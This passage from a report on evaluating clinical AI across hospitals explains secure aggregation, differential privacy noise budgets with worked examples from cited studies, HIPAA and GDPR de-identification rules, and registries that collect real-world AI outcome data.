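Hospitals can avoid the problem by adding their counts together before anyone sees them. Suppose three hospitals have 3, 7 and 5 deaths among patients with the alert, all too few to release. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts.

| | Deaths | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 3 | + 412 + 95 | 510 |
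| Hospital 2 | 7 | − 412 + 260 | −145 |
| Hospital 3 | 5 | − 95 − 260 | −350 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the coordinator learns that there were 15 deaths in total but nothing about any one hospital. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range so that each message looks random. This method, called *secure aggregation*, suits the regressions in sections 2 and 8, which require only totals over sites.

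Secure aggregation hides each site's contribution but not the total, so if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own count and learn the other's. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) measured what remains exposed in a study of gene activity. A membership test had an AUROC of 0.91 when a coordinator could see each site's contribution and 0.61 when secure aggregation hid it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They state that secure aggregation does not by itself limit what the final result reveals about a donor. Their method is a demanding case for privacy because each site in their lupus dataset would send about 165,000 numbers, and the whole dataset had only 261 people.

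Secure aggregation also hides information the coordinator needs to check the result. The methods in section 3 that give less weight to disagreeing sites need each site's figures. The check in section 8, where the coordinator leaves out one site and solves again, would reveal that site's contribution, which is the difference between the two totals. A group of hospitals may have to choose between hiding its members' results from the coordinator and being able to detect that one member's results don't belong in the average.

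### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits what any release can reveal about one person, whatever else the recipient knows. A procedure M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with your record in the data as with somebody else's in its place. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1. A small δ allows for rare exceptions. The value of ε is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

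For an average, the usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. If n people have values between 0 and B, changing one person's value moves the average by at most B/n. The site releases

average + Laplace noise with scale B/(n·ε)

The Laplace distribution is a symmetric, sharply peaked bell with a standard deviation of √2 times its scale. For a comparison of two groups, Koga, Chaudhuri and Page (2023), in *Differentially Private Multi-Site Treatment Effect Estimation*, give the variance that the noise adds as

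2B²(1/n₁² + 1/n₀²)/ε²

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with and without the treatment.

In the note-writing example from section 1, B is 400 if each hospital counts any time above 400 minutes as 400. At the small hospital, with 60 users and 60 non-users, the sampling error is 18.3 minutes. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 × 400/60 = 13.3 minutes, so the combined standard error is √(18.3² + 13.3²) = 22.6 minutes. The table gives the approximate 95% interval around the estimated saving for several values of ε.

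| Privacy budget ε | 60 users and 60 non-users | 600 users and 600 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | ±36 minutes | ±11 minutes |
| 1 | ±44 | ±12 |
| 0.5 | ±63 | ±12 |
| 0.1 | ±264 | ±28 |

Having ten times as many clinicians cuts the privacy noise by a factor of ten but the sampling error by only about three. Relative to sampling error, the noise is therefore tiny at large sites and substantial at small ones, which are the sites that most need help. The noise matters even less for rare outcomes in very large trials. In section 1's trial of an alert, with 73,000 patients in each group, noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.003 percentage points, compared with a sampling error of 0.07.

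Each additional statistic a hospital releases uses more of its privacy budget. If it also sends the standard error that inverse-variance weighting requires, it might use half its budget on the standard error. At the small hospital, a total of ε = 1 then gives ±63 minutes instead of ±44. Splitting the budget evenly over the 91 sums of a regression would make the noise in each 91 times larger. Better privacy accounting reduces that factor to roughly ten, which is still too much noise for sixty clinicians.

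If ten small hospitals each add the full noise at ε = 1, their combined interval is ±14 minutes. With secure aggregation, each hospital can add just a share of the noise, so that the shares together equal the full noise for one hospital. The interval then shrinks to ±12 minutes, the same as for a single hospital ten times the size. However, the hospitals have to trust one another, because any hospital that reveals its share of the noise weakens the protection for all of them.

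### Noisy sites and poor overlap

Koga and colleagues let each site choose its own privacy budget, so a large site can send a worse estimate than a small one. Their coordinator picks the subset of sites that gives the smallest estimated variance and averages their estimates, weighted by number of records. They tested this on an aspirin trial with about 19,000 stroke patients, split into two or three artificial sites, and on a Tennessee class-size experiment with 10,331 students, split by type of area. Choosing a subset generally gave the smallest error. Averaging all the sites did worst when one had added much more noise than the others.

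Suppose two hospitals each have 600 users and 600 non-users and differ only in that one uses ε = 1 and the other ε = 0.1. Their standard errors are 5.9 and 14.5 minutes. A plain average of their estimates has a standard error of 7.8 minutes, which is worse than using the first hospital alone, so including the second causes negative transfer. Inverse-variance weighting lowers the standard error to 5.5 minutes, and it is valid here because Koga and colleagues assume that the true effect is the same at every site. The case for dropping a site therefore seems weak, unless the reported variances are too noisy to use.

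Without randomization, protecting privacy takes more noise when few treated and untreated people are similar. Koga and colleagues estimate effects by matching each treated person with a similar untreated one. If a hospital has only one resident without the scribe, the analysis compares every resident who has it with that one person, whose record can greatly change the estimate. Koga and colleagues scale the noise to how sensitive the estimate is for datasets close to the actual one, because noise large enough to hide the worst conceivable case would not shrink as the hospital grew. In their simulations, the noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records when treated and untreated people were well balanced, and it grew as the balance got worse.

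*Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy* (2025) extends the theory to outcomes measured as time until an event, again with a separate privacy budget at each site.

### A measured cost: blood-clot devices

*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, October 2026) measured how accuracy falls as the privacy budget shrinks. The data were 8,617 public reports to the FDA about catheters that remove blood clots, of which 6,491 fell into five types of complication. Seven manufacturers and a group for all the rest stood in for sites. Each site sent only its counts and its years of reporting, with noise added. The accuracy score measures how well the resulting rates predicted reports held back from the analysis, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

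| Method | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| One set of rates for all sites, no noise | 2.93 |
| Separate rates for each site, no noise | 3.19 |
| Separate rates, ε ≈ 21.6 | 0.47 |
| Separate rates, ε ≈ 9.4 | −1.16 |
| Separate rates, ε ≈ 4.4 | −2.69 |
| Separate rates, ε ≈ 2.1 | −5.78 |
| Separate rates, ε ≈ 1.0 | −8.43 |

The loss from even the weakest privacy protection was far larger than the gain from separate rates. That protection is close to meaningless, since its bound is a factor of e^21.6, which is more than two billion.

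Much of the loss may come from the design. The sites sent noisy counts 200 times, each time for a random twentieth of their reports, and the privacy accounting included every round. But counts need to be added up only once. By the same accounting, a single release of the full counts should have met the same guarantee with about a twentieth of the noise.

Rijhwani also compared sending counts with *gradient exchange*, a version of section 2's multi-round analysis. The counts scored −5.78 at ε ≈ 2.1, and the gradients scored −26.58. But the gradient methods also scored −26.58 without noise, because they never moved from their starting point. Rijhwani did not tune the gradient methods' step size and calls them an unoptimized floor, so the comparison adds little to section 2's reasons for preferring sums.

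### What the law lets institutions release

US and EU law both leave aggregates largely free once they no longer identify anyone, but the two define that point differently.

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals two ways to de-identify data, in section 164.514(b). An expert can determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, most dates and areas smaller than a state, provided it knows of no way to identify a person from what is left. The second method is a poor test for summary statistics. Neither release in the opioid example contains a listed identifier, because the list allows a single category for ages 90 and over. CMS appears to recognize this weakness, because its data agreement requires researchers to meet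 both section 164.514(b) and its own rule on small cells.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such list. Under its Recital 26, information is anonymous if nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and technology. Mao and colleagues interpret this to mean that attack studies are relevant to whether a release is legal. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025), which concerns records held by several healthcare regions, says the answer depends on the number of data points, their distribution and the planned analysis. It also treats a statistic computed over all the regions together as unable to identify anyone. That is too optimistic if the regions release more than one, since two totals can cover groups that differ by a single person, and subtracting one total from the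 other then reveals that person's value.

The laws also differ in whom they protect. HIPAA covers patients' health information, so a table of clinicians' note-writing minutes may fall outside it. The GDPR protects any identifiable person, including clinicians.

Institutions that keep their records on site still have other legal duties. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* that under HIPAA and the GDPR, a computation counts as unauthorized processing if it runs after an approval has expired or for an unapproved purpose. Their earlier review of 89 federated methods for healthcare found that 87 did not verify the identity of the participating computers. They built a platform that checks each site's approval while a study runs and keeps signed records of every step, and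 installed it at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. Their accuracy results come from a simulated federation.

### Registries of AI outcomes

Hospitals could avoid negotiating all this for each new tool if a standing registry collected the same statistics from every hospital. In March 2024, 16 hospitals and health systems announced the Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network (TRAIN), with Microsoft supplying the technology. According to Microsoft's *New consortium of healthcare leaders announces formation of Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network* (2024), members would help develop a federated national registry of real-world AI outcomes and would not share data or algorithms with one another. The members included Mass General Brigham, the largest system in the scribe study in section 8.

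The registry does not seem to have got far. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Healthcare Leaders Expand Trustworthy & Responsible AI Network to Europe* describes the later European branch as still "working toward" a federated registry. Healthcare Management's *NHS trust group joins European network for responsible use of AI* also describes the registry as a future project. Neither branch appears to have published outcome figures.

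The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry compares the output of imaging AI with radiologists' reports. This can show that a product's accuracy is falling at one hospital, but not whether patients do better because of the product.

ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates medical device safety, collects reports of problems. Taylor reported in August 2026, in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, that healthcare providers could now use its reporting network for AI. Such reports can reveal a dangerous fault quickly, but they can't measure a deployment effect. Like the FDA's catheter reports, they don't include a count of how often people used the device, and hospitals differ in how readily they report.

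On November 18, 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help develop the method, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. The stated aim is to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. To estimate the effect of deploying a device, the hospitals would also have to send outcomes for similar patients treated without it.
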